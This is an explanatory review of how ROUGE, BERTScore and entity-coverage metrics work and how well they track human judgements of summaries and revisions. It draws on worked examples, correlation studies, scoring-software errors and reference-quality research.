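# Whether ROUGE and entity-coverage scores can show that a revised text is better, and what happens when a model is optimised against its own metric

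## What do ROUGE and entity coverage measure, and what would it take to certify a revision?

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of scores that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for evaluating machine-written summaries. Each score rises with the number of words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text, usually a summary of the same document written by a person. Entity coverage is a cruder measure, the share of the people, places, organisations and dates in a source text that also appear in a text written from it.

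Teams often conclude that a new text is better because its ROUGE or entity-coverage score went up after they changed their summariser or had a language model rewrite a draft. Whether that conclusion follows depends on what the score measures.

Such scores are appealing mostly because having people grade summaries is slow and expensive. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021) give this as the reason automatic metrics exist in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*. The "U" in ROUGE, Lin's name for the scores, stands for "understudy", since they take the place of a human judge. ROUGE is therefore a proxy score, a measurable number that stands in for the quality people care about.

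More than twenty years later, ROUGE is still the usual choice. Casola, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Should Not Ignore Variation*, looked at the 21 papers with "summarization" in their titles at the 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference in the field. Nineteen used a metric that needs a reference text. ROUGE appeared in 71% of the papers and BERTScore, a newer metric, in 52%. The sample is small, but the pattern is clear. Casola and colleagues attribute it to simplicity, low computing needs, easy transfer to other languages and reproducibility. They also point out that using these metrics means assuming an output is better the more it resembles what a human wrote.

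The habit has spread to longer texts. In *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024) present STORM, a system that researches a topic through simulated interviews and then writes an encyclopedia-style article. They report ROUGE, entity recall and rubric-based grades from a language model. *DeFine* (2025), a dataset for training systems to write long articles, comes with the same combination. In *Cost-efficient generative AI summarization for scalable automated essay scoring in educational assessment*, Hua (July 2026) used ROUGE and entity coverage to compare GPT-5 models that shorten student essays.

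### How ROUGE counts shared words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 works with single words, ROUGE-2 with word pairs, and ROUGE-N is the general name. To find the number of matches, M, the scorer takes each distinct n-gram in the reference text, notes how often it occurs there and how often it occurs in the output, keeps the smaller of the two numbers, and adds these up. Keeping the smaller number stops repetition from paying. If the reference text contains "Acme" once, an output that repeats "Acme" five times still earns one match. Three scores follow from M:

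- ROUGE-N recall = M ÷ number of n-grams in the reference text
- ROUGE-N precision = M ÷ number of n-grams in the output
- ROUGE-N F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The F1 formula simplifies to 2M divided by the total number of n-grams in the two texts, which makes several later calculations easy. Some papers report scores as fractions between 0 and 1, and others multiply them by 100 and report points.

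ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, recall is L divided by the number of words in the reference text, precision is L divided by the number of words in the output, and F1 combines the two as before. ROUGE-L is sensitive to word order across a whole sentence, while ROUGE-2 is sensitive only to the order of adjacent words.

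The choice between recall and F1 can reverse a comparison. In *ROUGE 2.0*, a proposed update of the scores, Ganesan (2018) gives an example with two summaries. One has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.462 and a precision of 0.750; the other has a recall of 0.692 and a precision of 0.196. The second summary scores higher on recall but lower on F1, 0.305 to 0.571. Dividing recall by precision gives a summary's length relative to its reference text, so the second summary must be about three and a half times as long as the reference, and the first must be shorter than it. When Ganesan removes very common words such as "the" before counting, both summaries have a recall of 0.800. A ROUGE score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing settings such as whether it is recall or F1 and whether common words were removed.

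The choice of reference also matters. Hua computes ROUGE between each summary and the student essay it condenses, so a summary a quarter as long as its essay has too few words to reach a ROUGE-1 recall above 0.25, however good it is.

All these scores match words by their spelling, so ROUGE finds no overlap between "sued" and "took to court", a limitation that Ganesan stresses. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) replaces exact matches with the similarity between vectors that a language model assigns to each word in its context. BERTScore precision pairs each word of the output with the most similar word in the reference text and averages the similarities. Recall does the same starting from the reference text, and F1 combines the two.

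### How the entity scores work

Counting entities takes two tools. The first is an entity recogniser, a model that labels every token (a word or punctuation mark) in a text. In a common scheme the label marks the token as the beginning of an entity, the inside of one, or outside any. In "Barack Obama visited Harvard University" the labels would run beginning, inside, outside, beginning, inside, which yields a list of two entities. The other tool is a matching rule, which determines when an item on one list counts as the same as an item on another. With the lists in hand, the scores are simple fractions:

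- entity coverage = entities of the source text that also appear in the output ÷ all entities of the source text
- entity recall = entities of the reference text that also appear in the output ÷ all entities of the reference text
- entity density = distinct entities in the output ÷ tokens in the output

A summary can have high entity recall but low entity coverage. Suppose an article names 40 entities, the reference summary names five of them, and a system's summary names those five and one more. Entity recall is 5 out of 5 and entity coverage is 6 out of 40. The low coverage is not a fault, because a summary is supposed to leave things out. Recall doesn't penalise these omissions, but it relies on the writer of the reference having chosen the right five entities.

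Papers use these names inconsistently. *ExpArt-KG* (2026), on generating descriptions of artworks, uses "entity coverage" for the share of the reference text's entities that appear in the output, defined above as entity recall. Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, call the same quantity "recall-target". They pair it with a precision score against the reference text and a score for the share of the output's entities that occur anywhere in the source text. This last score checks for invented names, and a summary that contains one cannot get a perfect score just by adding more names from the source.

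Entity-coverage scores depend on the tool that finds the names and the rule that matches them. Nan and colleagues use the spaCy recogniser and accept a match if any part of a name, other than a stop word such as "the", occurs in the other text. "Obama" therefore matches "Barack Obama", as intended. Read literally, the rule also lets "Harvard University" match a document that mentions only Yale University, because both names contain "University". Nan and colleagues checked ten summaries by hand and found no errors, but that is a very small sample. They leave out dates, times and numerals, because these take too many forms to match reliably. Shao and colleagues use a different recogniser, FLAIR. *LiRA* (2025), a system that writes literature reviews, uses SciSpacy because scientific reviews are full of technical terms. The same entity recall in two of these papers may therefore be based on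 quite different lists of entities.

Entity density, the number of entities per token, can by contrast be computed from the text alone with an entity recogniser, without a source or reference text. *From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) measured it on summaries of 100 news articles. Human-written summaries averaged 8.8 entities in 60 tokens, a density of about 0.15. Summaries that GPT-4 wrote from a plain request for a very short summary had a density of 0.12.

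### A worked example

Take as the reference text "Acme sued Borealis over a patent in Texas", and two candidate texts:

- Text A: "Borealis sued Acme over a patent in Texas"
- Text B: "In Texas Acme took Borealis to court alleging patent infringement"

Text A gets the lawsuit backwards, while Text B reports it correctly in different words. The results below assume that the scorer ignores capital letters.

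| Score | Text A (false) | Text B (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Entity recall | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Text A has the same eight words as the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision, recall and F1 are all 1.00. Text B has ten words, five of which are in the reference ("in", "Texas", "Acme", "Borealis" and "patent"). Its recall is 5/8, its precision 5/10, and its F1 10/18, or 0.56.

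For ROUGE-2, the reference text and text A have seven word pairs each. Four match, all in "over a patent in Texas", so F1 is 8/14, or 0.57. Text B has nine pairs and only "in Texas" matches, so its F1 is 2/16, or 0.13.

ROUGE-L does penalise text A for swapping the two names, but it penalises text B much more for changing the phrasing. Text A names the wrong plaintiff, yet it scores 0.75 because the longest common subsequence, "sued over a patent in Texas", has six words out of eight. Text B keeps only "Acme", "Borealis" and "patent" in the right order and scores 6/18, or 0.33.

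Entity recall cannot distinguish the texts, because Acme, Borealis and Texas occur in both. *ExpArt-KG* adds a co-occurrence score, which counts pairs of entities that appear close together, but this would not help either, because all three pairs are present in each text. Nan and colleagues say that their metrics do not cover errors like this, where the entities are real but the relation between them is wrong. Entity density is even slightly higher for the false text, at 3/8 against 3/10.

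Suppose text B is a draft and text A is its revision. The revision raises ROUGE-1 by 44 points and leaves entity recall unchanged, but it turns a correct sentence into a false one. This example was chosen to make the scores look bad, and real summaries seldom fail so clearly. It shows that ROUGE can rise sharply while accuracy falls, but not how often this happens.

### What certification would require

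A score certifies a revision as better if a reader can tell from the score alone which text is better. Four conditions must hold for this.

The higher score must go to the text that informed readers would prefer. "Informed" means that the readers know the source text, since a reader who does not know who sued whom might well prefer text A for its plainness. Researchers test this condition by correlating a metric with human ratings, and they do so at two levels that support different claims. Both start from the same data, in which several systems have each summarised the same set of documents and every summary has a metric score and a human rating. As Deutsch and colleagues define them in their 2021 paper:

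- System-level correlation averages each system's metric scores over all documents, averages its human ratings likewise, and correlates the two sets of averages across systems.
- Summary-level correlation takes one document at a time, correlates the scores and ratings of the different systems' summaries of it, and then averages the results over documents.

A metric can agree with readers about which system is better on average, yet disagree with them on every article. Suppose two systems, Old and New, summarise four articles. On two of them, New scores 3 points higher than Old on the metric, but readers rate it 1 point lower. On the other two, New scores 1 point lower on the metric, but readers rate it 3 points higher. Averaged over the four articles, New is ahead by 1 point both on the metric and with readers.

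A claim that a rewriting step improves summaries on average needs system-level evidence. Choosing between a draft and its revision requires summary-level evidence, whether an editor makes the choice or a program accepts or rejects each rewrite according to its score.

Kendall's tau is a common measure for either level. Ignoring ties, it is the share of pairs that the metric and the readers rank the same way, minus the share they rank differently. A tau of 0.5 means they rank three pairs out of four the same way, and a tau of 0 means their agreement is no better than chance.

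A metric must also agree with human judgments on differences as small as those that papers report. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, point out that the usual tests of a metric include many easy pairs, where one system is clearly better than the other. In practice, a new system is only a little better than the last. Their survey of recent conference papers found an average reported gain of 0.5 ROUGE-1 points on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news articles and summaries. When the output and the reference text are both 60 words long, one more matching word raises ROUGE-1 F1 by about 1.7 points, so the average gain amounts to roughly one more matching word in every three summaries. Deutsch and colleagues would call a metric good only if a small difference in score reliably indicates a difference in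 quality. At gaps of this size, they find almost no correlation between ROUGE-1 and human rankings.

Statistical significance does not settle whether a revised text is better. The CNN/DailyMail test set has 11,490 articles, enough to make a ranking of systems by ROUGE almost perfectly repeatable, but that ranking still reflects only word overlap. Against the strongest alternative, STORM gained 1.56 points of ROUGE-1, 0.19 of ROUGE-L and 1.53 of entity recall, and only the gain in entity recall was statistically significant. It brought entity recall to 14.1%, or about one in seven of the entities in the human-written article. The significance test makes it unlikely that this gain is an accident of the sample, but it doesn't show whether a reader would notice the difference.

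The score must not rise for reasons unrelated to quality, most obviously length. Adding words to a text can never lower its ROUGE recall, entity recall or entity coverage. A summary that copies the whole source text has an entity coverage of 100%. F1 offers some protection, but less than one might expect. It follows from the formula that an extra word raises the expected ROUGE-1 F1 whenever its chance of matching is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 0.40, any word with more than a 20% chance of matching raises the expected score. A common word like "of" may easily exceed that if the reference text still has unmatched instances of it.

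Entity density has the opposite weakness, since cutting harmless connecting words raises it. Adams and colleagues describe length as a strong confounder in evaluating summaries, and designed their experiment to keep it nearly constant. *ExpArt-KG* controls for length with a penalty factor that stays at 1 until a text is as long as its reference and then falls exponentially, reaching about 0.37 at twice that length. This discourages padding, but it also treats the length of one reference text as the right length.

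Finally, the score must stay valid on texts produced by optimising it. A correlation measured on one set of summaries carries over to new texts only so far as they resemble those summaries, and optimising for the score is meant to make them different. A program that generates many rewrites and keeps the one closest to the reference text would discard text B and keep text A, and it would do so more reliably with more rewrites to choose from.

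Adams and colleagues tested a mild case of the same thing, using repeated revision to push up a measurable quantity. They asked GPT-4 for a deliberately vague summary, then had it rewrite the text four times, adding one to three missing entities each time without increasing the length. The average number of entities rose from 6.4 to 12.1, while the length stayed between 67 and 72 tokens. The number of entities per token rose at every step, from 0.089 to 0.167, and ended above the human level of 0.151, but the version readers most often ranked first had been rewritten only once.

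## Does a higher ROUGE score mean a better summary?

A large gap in ROUGE between two systems is fair evidence that readers will prefer the higher-scoring one, but a gap of half a point, the size papers typically report, is almost no evidence. ROUGE is also poor at picking the best of several summaries of the same article. The main studies behind these findings date from 2019 to 2022 and tested systems that are now long out of date. Newer studies of summaries by large language models mostly find even weaker agreement between ROUGE and human judgement.

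### Choosing between summaries of one article

In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019), Böhm, Gao and colleagues accepted that ROUGE ranks systems well on average, but doubted that it could separate good summaries of a single article from bad ones. They took 500 CNN/DailyMail articles, each with four summaries from summarisation systems and one reference summary. Five crowd workers had rated the overall quality of every summary from −1 to 1. The rank correlation between ROUGE and the average rating was 0.29 for ROUGE-1, 0.26 for ROUGE-2 and 0.27 for ROUGE-L, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

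They also tested whether ROUGE could pick out good summaries, which is closer to the choice an editor or a program faces. They called a summary good if its average rating was at least 0.5 and it ranked in the top two of the five. Only about 40% of the summaries selected by ROUGE were good, and the selection missed more than half of the good ones. Leaving ties aside, at most two summaries in five can be good, so up to 40% of random picks could be good too. Summaries with the highest possible rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 as summaries that readers liked less.

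The references may distort these numbers, because a reference compared with itself gets a perfect ROUGE score whatever readers think of it. Crowd ratings are also noisy, as a larger rating project found a year later.

### Ranking whole systems

In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) collected ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency (whether the article supports every statement), fluency and relevance. The crowd workers' scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. The experts also disagreed a good deal with one another until a second round, when they could see each other's scores and reconsider their own.

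The table gives the system-level correlation between ROUGE and the expert ratings, as Kendall's tau.

| Score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A tau of 0.53 means that the ROUGE-1 and expert rankings agree on the order of about 76% of the pairs of systems. A tau of 0.07 means they agree on about 54%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. The test favoured ROUGE because each article had 11 reference summaries instead of the usual one. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the correlation with consistency is fairly high because most systems of the time copied much of their wording from the article. If so, the correlation may not hold for systems that paraphrase more.

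Two of the systems had nearly the same ROUGE scores but very different ratings. Lead-3, a standard baseline that returns an article's first three sentences, scored 39.9 on ROUGE-1. Improve-abs, a 2018 system that composes its own sentences, scored within a tenth of a point of that on ROUGE-1 and more than a point higher on ROUGE-L. The experts gave lead-3 4.16 for coherence and 4.98 for consistency, compared with 2.28 and 3.27 for Improve-abs.

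Sixteen systems are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. Deutsch and colleagues (2021) repeatedly resampled the SummEval systems and articles and recalculated tau each time. For ROUGE-2, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 might put anywhere from 9% to 54% of pairs of systems in the wrong order. They think the true figure is probably not near either extreme. The interval was narrower, 0.49 to 0.74, on an older dataset with 58 systems from the 2008 Text Analysis Conference (TAC).

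Even a precise figure would reveal little about small gains, because it includes the easy pairs, where one system is clearly better. In 2022 Deutsch and colleagues recalculated the correlation without them:

1. They computed each system's average ROUGE-1 over the whole test set.
2. They listed every possible pair of systems and kept only those less than 0.5 points apart, since 0.5 was the average gain in their survey of papers.
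3. They computed tau from the remaining pairs, comparing the order by ROUGE with the order by human ratings.

They did this for SummEval and for REALSumm, another set of human ratings of CNN/DailyMail summaries.

| Ratings | Tau, all pairs | Tau, pairs less than 0.5 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| SummEval (16 systems) | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| REALSumm (25 systems) | 0.73 | 0.00 |

On SummEval, only about a fifth of the 120 possible pairs, or roughly 24, were that close. A tau of 0.08 means that ROUGE ordered about 13 of them the same way as the raters and 11 the opposite way. Reversing ROUGE's order on a single pair would change tau by 0.08.

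The human ratings are a weak point too. When Deutsch and colleagues redrew the sample of rated articles, the human ranking of the systems shifted noticeably. Systems of similar quality are the most likely to swap places. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from noise in the ratings. Deutsch and colleagues present the figures as the best estimates the available data allow.

### What the matching words have in common

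Part of the explanation may be that most of the words ROUGE matches reveal little about whether two summaries contain the same information. Deutsch and Roth (2020), in *Understanding the Extent to which Summarization Evaluation Metrics Measure the Information Quality*, traced ROUGE-1 scores back to the individual words that matched. They used TAC 2008 summaries in which expert annotators had given the same mark to phrases that state the same thing. On average, at most 25% of the matches were between words in phrases with the same mark. The rest were between words in phrases that state different things.

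Deutsch and Roth then sorted the matches by grammatical role. On the TAC summaries, 70.6% involved words that indicate the topic, such as nouns, names and verbs, and 54.6% involved stop words such as "the". The percentages overlap because the "the" in "the patent" counts both as a stop word and as part of a topic phrase. Only 2.2% of the matches belonged to a matching statement, meaning a verb together with its subject, its object or both. On CNN/DailyMail, that share was 6.7%.

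The earlier Acme and Borealis example works the same way. The false text has all eight words of the reference, but none of them belongs to a matching statement, because the subject and object of "sued" are swapped.

The 2.2% figure undercounts shared meaning because it depends on matching words. If the reference has "Acme sued Borealis" and a summary has "Acme took Borealis to court", the statements mean the same, but the verbs differ, so the matching names count only towards topic. The 25% figure is fairer because the annotators judged meaning. ROUGE can still be useful when the share is low, because a summary on the right topics will often contain the right facts. When Deutsch and Roth compared a 2017 system with a stronger one from 2019, ROUGE-1 rose from 39.2 to 41.9, and the overlap in complete subject-verb-object statements rose from 5.8 to 7.1.

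ROUGE-1 also ignores word order. Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, tested the consequences on summaries of British companies' annual reports. They damaged summaries by a small version of T5, an older language model, in three ways and counted how often each metric scored the intact version strictly higher than the damaged one.

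| Metric | Neighbouring words swapped | Words dropped | Words replaced by a model's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0% | 83% | 98% |
| ROUGE-2 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| ROUGE-L | 98% | 92% | 99% |
| BERTScore | 63% | 61% | 67% |

ROUGE-1 gave the shuffled and intact versions identical scores every time because it ignores word order. ROUGE-2 detected every shuffle and beat BERTScore on all three tests. However, the dataset suits ROUGE-2 because the reference summaries are passages copied from the reports. A system that finds the right passage will match long stretches word for word, and any damage to the text breaks those matches. The study also has no human ratings, and detecting scrambled text is much easier than ranking two well-formed summaries.

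### How much depends on the reference text

ROUGE measures similarity to a reference, so a high score indicates a good summary only if the reference is worth imitating. The CNN/DailyMail references, which are bullet-point highlights from the news sites joined into a paragraph, often aren't. In 2020, raters who scored summaries of these articles out of 7 gave lead-3 an average of 6.23 and the references 5.54. Part of the gap comes from length, since lead-3 is about 50% longer and longer summaries can cover more. After a statistical adjustment for length, lead-3 is still slightly ahead, at 5.68.

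In 20 of 143 comparisons, the raters put lead-3 ahead of the reference by three points or more. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point, often because whoever wrote the highlights assumed that readers had seen the headline. Ten contained information not in the article. The experts in the study by Fabbri and colleagues also preferred lead-3, giving it 4.16 for coherence against 3.26 for the references, and 4.14 for relevance against 3.77.

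A system that reproduced these references exactly would score 100 on ROUGE-1 and lead-3 scores about 40, but readers would, on average, prefer lead-3.

Better references would not entirely remove the difficulty, because competent writers summarise the same text differently. In *References Matter* (2025), a later version of their paper on variation, Casola and colleagues scored each human summary in three datasets against the other human summaries of the same document. The average ROUGE-L was only 25 to 29 points. On SummEval, the highest- and lowest-scoring human summaries of an article were about 35 ROUGE-1 points apart on average, while the outputs of all the systems were less than 20 points apart.

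To see whether this affects system rankings, Casola and colleagues drew one human summary at random for each document, ranked the systems by their scores against it, and repeated this 100 times. On a dataset of very short summaries, the rankings were stable. On the other two datasets, the ROUGE rankings were mostly weakly to moderately correlated with one another, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Two teams with equally good references could therefore disagree about which system is better, even if they used the same systems, articles and metric.

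*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) replaces the datasets' reference summaries with ones written by a large language model. It cites earlier findings that high-quality references bring reference-based scores closer to human preferences, and that people preferred language-model summaries to those of freelance writers up to 84% of the time. Casola and colleagues warn that language models write with less variety than people do, so using their summaries as references could introduce a new bias. A system might then score higher for sounding like the model that wrote the references.

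### Summaries by large language models

The quality of the references matters more as systems begin to write better summaries than the references. Casola and colleagues had three master's students in computational linguistics rate summaries of 48 documents from 12 genres, without knowing whether a person or a language model had written each one. Claude 3.5, the highest-rated of the four models, averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence and 4.26 for relevance. The human summaries, which also served as references, averaged 4.54 and 4.22. Once a summary is better than its reference, improving it more can easily make it less similar to the reference and lower its ROUGE score.

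ROUGE scores for these summaries correlated little or not at all with the ratings of individual texts, and less than they did for the older systems in SummEval. Adding references improved the correlation on SummEval, but here it either had no effect or made the correlation slightly worse. Casola and colleagues did not attempt a system-level correlation because they had only four models to rank.

A similar mismatch had already appeared with GPT-3. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recount in *LLM-ReSum* that people substantially preferred summaries GPT-3 wrote from a prompt to those from earlier systems trained for the task, even though the GPT-3 summaries had much lower ROUGE scores. This is worse than a weak correlation, because anyone who relied on ROUGE would have chosen the older systems.

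Nguyen and colleagues also ran their own comparison of 14 metrics, using more than 1,500 rated summaries from seven datasets. The documents ranged from short news stories to patents and government reports of up to 27,000 words. ROUGE correlated weakly or negatively with human judgement. But they focus on evaluation without reference summaries, so their result may not fully apply to how people normally use ROUGE.

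*Information Satisfaction*, a paper from August 2026, reports even lower agreement. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B summarised research papers, and readers chose between pairs of these summaries. Agreement between each metric and the readers' choices, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.08 for ROUGE-1, 0.12 for ROUGE-2 and 0.03 for ROUGE-L. This was hardly a fair test of ROUGE, because the "references" were just the papers' titles strung together. But two language models prompted to act as judges did no better, with overall scores of −0.04 and −0.10, so these readers' choices may have been hard to predict.

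The evidence that ROUGE does worse on newer systems is therefore suggestive, but it comes from a few quite different experiments. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic metrics, describes the same problem across the field. Studies differ in their tasks, correlation measures and quality of human ratings, and many find no correlation or contradict one another.

### Faulty software and unreported settings

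These comparisons also depend on ROUGE being calculated correctly. In *Rogue Scores*, Grusky (2023) reviewed 2,834 machine-learning papers that report ROUGE and found that only 20% gave enough detail to repeat the calculation. Only 35% named the software they used, and 76% of the packages they cited contain scoring errors. Grusky compared 17 packages with Lin's original program and found errors in all but one. If papers that don't name their software use faulty packages at the same rate, more than 2,000 papers are affected.

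A Microsoft package confuses two settings of the original ROUGE program, so it gives recall more weight than precision and inflates scores. A Google package can produce different results when run twice on the same texts.

Correct software also gives different scores under different settings. Grusky measured the effect on lead-3. Stemming, which reduces words to a common root so that "patents" matches "patent", raised ROUGE-1 by 1.68 points. Removing stop words lowered it by 2.21, and reporting recall instead of F1 raised it by 10.88. All three changes are larger than the average difference between the top five CNN/DailyMail systems, which was 0.50.

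The summarization systems BART and PEGASUS have nearly identical published ROUGE-1 scores, 44.16 and 44.17. According to Grusky, the PEGASUS score appears to use stemming and the BART score does not. If stemming raised BART's score as much as it raised lead-3's, BART's score would be more than 1.5 points higher than PEGASUS's.

As a demonstration, Grusky looked for the faulty package and settings that would give lead-3 the highest score. Its ROUGE-1 rose from 40.34 to 73.89, above the best published system's 47.78, although its three-sentence summaries had not changed.

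Faults like these distort comparisons most when researchers copy a competing system's score from an earlier paper. If one team scores both texts with the same package and settings, many of the errors will affect both scores about equally.

The tests on financial summaries have this weakness too, because Zmandar and colleagues used Ganesan's ROUGE 2.0 package, which Grusky found gave wrong scores for more than nine summaries in ten. The result for ROUGE-1 and shuffled words is unaffected, since it follows from the definition. The problem has persisted since Grusky's review. *LLM as a Meta-Judge* (2026) reports that the default ROUGE tokeniser, which splits text into words, discards Cyrillic letters. ROUGE scores for Ukrainian text are therefore close to meaningless unless someone changes the default.

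### The case for ROUGE

ROUGE still has advantages. It takes little compute, and it gives the same result every time if the software works correctly and the settings are fixed. Neither human raters nor language models are guaranteed to be that consistent.

ROUGE is also useful for comparing systems whose scores are far apart. Deutsch and colleagues found that it usually ranks systems correctly when they differ by 5 to 10 ROUGE points, and that most of its overall correlation with human ratings comes from such pairs. They think ROUGE has probably helped the field progress for this reason. Many of the small gains that papers report may be illusory, but if scores keep rising over several years, the systems are probably getting better. This argument supports using ROUGE to track long-term progress, but it is little help in judging a single small gain.

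Extra references also help, at least for older systems. On SummEval, Casola and colleagues found that more references per article made rankings more stable and brought scores closer to human ratings. Averaging a summary's scores over all the references generally works better than keeping only the highest. The highest score needed five to ten references per article to become as stable as BERTScore was with one.

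But extra references are expensive. SummEval has 11 references for each of its 100 articles, while the full CNN/DailyMail test set has one for each of its 11,490. Paying people to write ten more summaries of every article would remove much of ROUGE's appeal. A team could instead pay readers to compare the two systems' summaries directly, as Deutsch and colleagues recommend when the scores are close.

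## What does a count of entities leave out?

Entities are attractive to count because a writer can paraphrase a sentence by changing almost every word but usually has to keep the names. A summary that says "took to court" instead of "sued" loses ROUGE points, but its mention of "Texas" still matches. Names also tend to carry specific information, which is why Hua uses entity coverage to check whether a summary keeps the facts. If a system researches a topic and its article names many of the same people and places as an expert's, it probably found some of the same material.

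A name in a text is only a sign that the text may also state a related fact. The text could leave that fact out, and another text could state it without using the name.

### Names without facts

Take a reference text about an invented bridge: "Ida Falk designed the Orsa Bridge, which Corvo Steel built for the town of Brenna. Mayor Per Lind closed it after the flood of 1931." If dates don't count, it has five entities. An editor has a draft and two possible revisions:

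- Draft: "Ida Falk designed the Orsa Bridge, which closed after a flood."
- Names added: the draft, followed by "Corvo Steel, Brenna and Per Lind were also involved."
- Facts added: "Ida Falk designed the Orsa Bridge, which the mayor closed after the flood of 1931."

| Text | Entity recall | Entities per word | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 2 of 5 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Names added | 5 of 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
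| Facts added | 2 of 5 | 0.13 | 0.75 |

The extra sentence of names brings recall to 100%, although readers can't tell from it whether Per Lind was the mayor or the builder. The other revision explains who closed the bridge and when, but its recall stays at two out of five and its entity density falls. ROUGE-1 happens to rank the two revisions correctly here, but it also scores the list of names well above the draft.

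A scorer that compares names gives no credit when a text calls Per Lind "the mayor". The count also depends on the recogniser. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (Alambo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) uses one trained on a collection labelled for chemicals and diseases. That recogniser suits medical abstracts but would find little to count in the story of the bridge.

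Entity recall also ignores what a text says about each name, a larger problem that better matching would not fix. Nan and colleagues left relations between entities to later work because the tools for extracting them were not accurate enough in 2021. Language models have since made extracting them easier. *LC-Eval* (2025), a bilingual benchmark of how well models handle long documents, uses GPT-4o to list the relationships between entities in a reference answer and check how many of them a model's answer shares, by meaning rather than wording. "Ida Falk designed the Orsa Bridge" would count as a relationship, while a vague "were also involved" should earn little or nothing. The score then depends on GPT-4o identifying and matching these relationships correctly.

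### How length drives coverage

Entity coverage, the share of the source text's entities that survive, depends heavily on how much of the source the writer keeps. In Hua's study, GPT-5's shortened essays averaged 94% coverage, but they were 89% as long as the originals. Alambo and colleagues had five models summarise biomedical texts averaging roughly 3,000 to 5,000 words in at most 210 tokens each. Coverage was between 5% and 11% in every set-up. Neither result shows whether the models kept the right entities.

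Hua also found that coverage was higher when a summary was longer relative to its essay, and lower for essays with higher grades, which tend to be longer and need more cutting.

The same study includes a rare check on whether extra coverage is useful. Hua fed the summaries to a program that grades essays and measured how well its grades agreed with those of human raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

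| Summariser | Entity coverage | Agreement with human grades |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.3% | 0.835 |
| GPT-5 mini | 93.3% | 0.844 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.9% | 0.833 |

The differences in agreement are too small to show that GPT-5 mini's summaries were the best. Still, a five-point difference in coverage had almost no effect on the grades. The program also used features of the original essays, such as their length and vocabulary, which may have made up for some of what the summaries lost.

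### Invented names

An invented name doesn't lower recall, but it does lower precision against the source, the score that Nan and colleagues use to detect such names. In their example, a summary compares coffee drinking in Italy and the Netherlands with the UK, which the article never mentions.

They traced many of these invented entities to the training data. In XSum, a collection of news articles, the reference summary is often the article's first sentence and the source text is the rest. About 21% of the entities in the references don't appear in the source, so a model trained on them learns to add names that the source doesn't contain. Nan and colleagues removed the examples with unsupported entities and retrained the model. Precision against the source rose from 93.9% to 98.2%, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.6 to 45.4 and entity recall from 80.1% to 79.4%, so the model would have seemed slightly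 worse if judged by ROUGE and recall alone.

*Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency* (2022) reports a similar pattern for a model that can copy entities directly from the source. The model's consistency with the source rose by 2.28 points on average over four datasets, while its score for choosing the important content fell by only 0.06. Using only names that appear in the source is largely a separate skill from choosing the right ones.

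Precision has the opposite bias from recall, because a cautious text that names almost nothing scores well. After the retraining, the summary of the coffee article attributed the desire to drink coffee to DNA and named no country.

Precision also penalises some true statements. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) distinguishes invented entities from correct ones that a reader could not infer from the source. If an article refers only to "the French president" and a revision adds the right name, precision against the source may fall. Whether it should fall depends on the task. A summary of a contract should probably stay within the contract, but an encyclopedia article may need the name.

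Reporting entity precision and recall together fixes some of these problems, but the result can still conflict with ROUGE. Alambo and colleagues trained models with lists of entities and related medical facts as extra input. For one model, LED, the F1 of entity precision and recall against the reference rose from 18.9 to 26.1, while ROUGE-1 fell from 36.2 to 33.3. Both scores rose for Pegasus and fell for BART. They attribute the drops in ROUGE to new wording, which is plausible, but without human ratings the scores can't show whether LED's summaries improved.

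### Wikipedia-style articles

Entity recall makes the most sense when a system is supposed to cover a topic broadly. Shao and colleagues used it to evaluate the articles and outlines produced by STORM, their article-writing system. For outlines, they compared only the entities in section headings and added "heading soft recall", which uses vectors from a language model to compare headings by meaning.

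Ten experienced Wikipedia editors then compared STORM's articles on 20 topics with those of the strongest alternative, which also searches the web and works from an outline. Two editors read each pair. The editors preferred STORM in 26 of the 40 comparisons, so their overall preference matched the ranking by entity recall.

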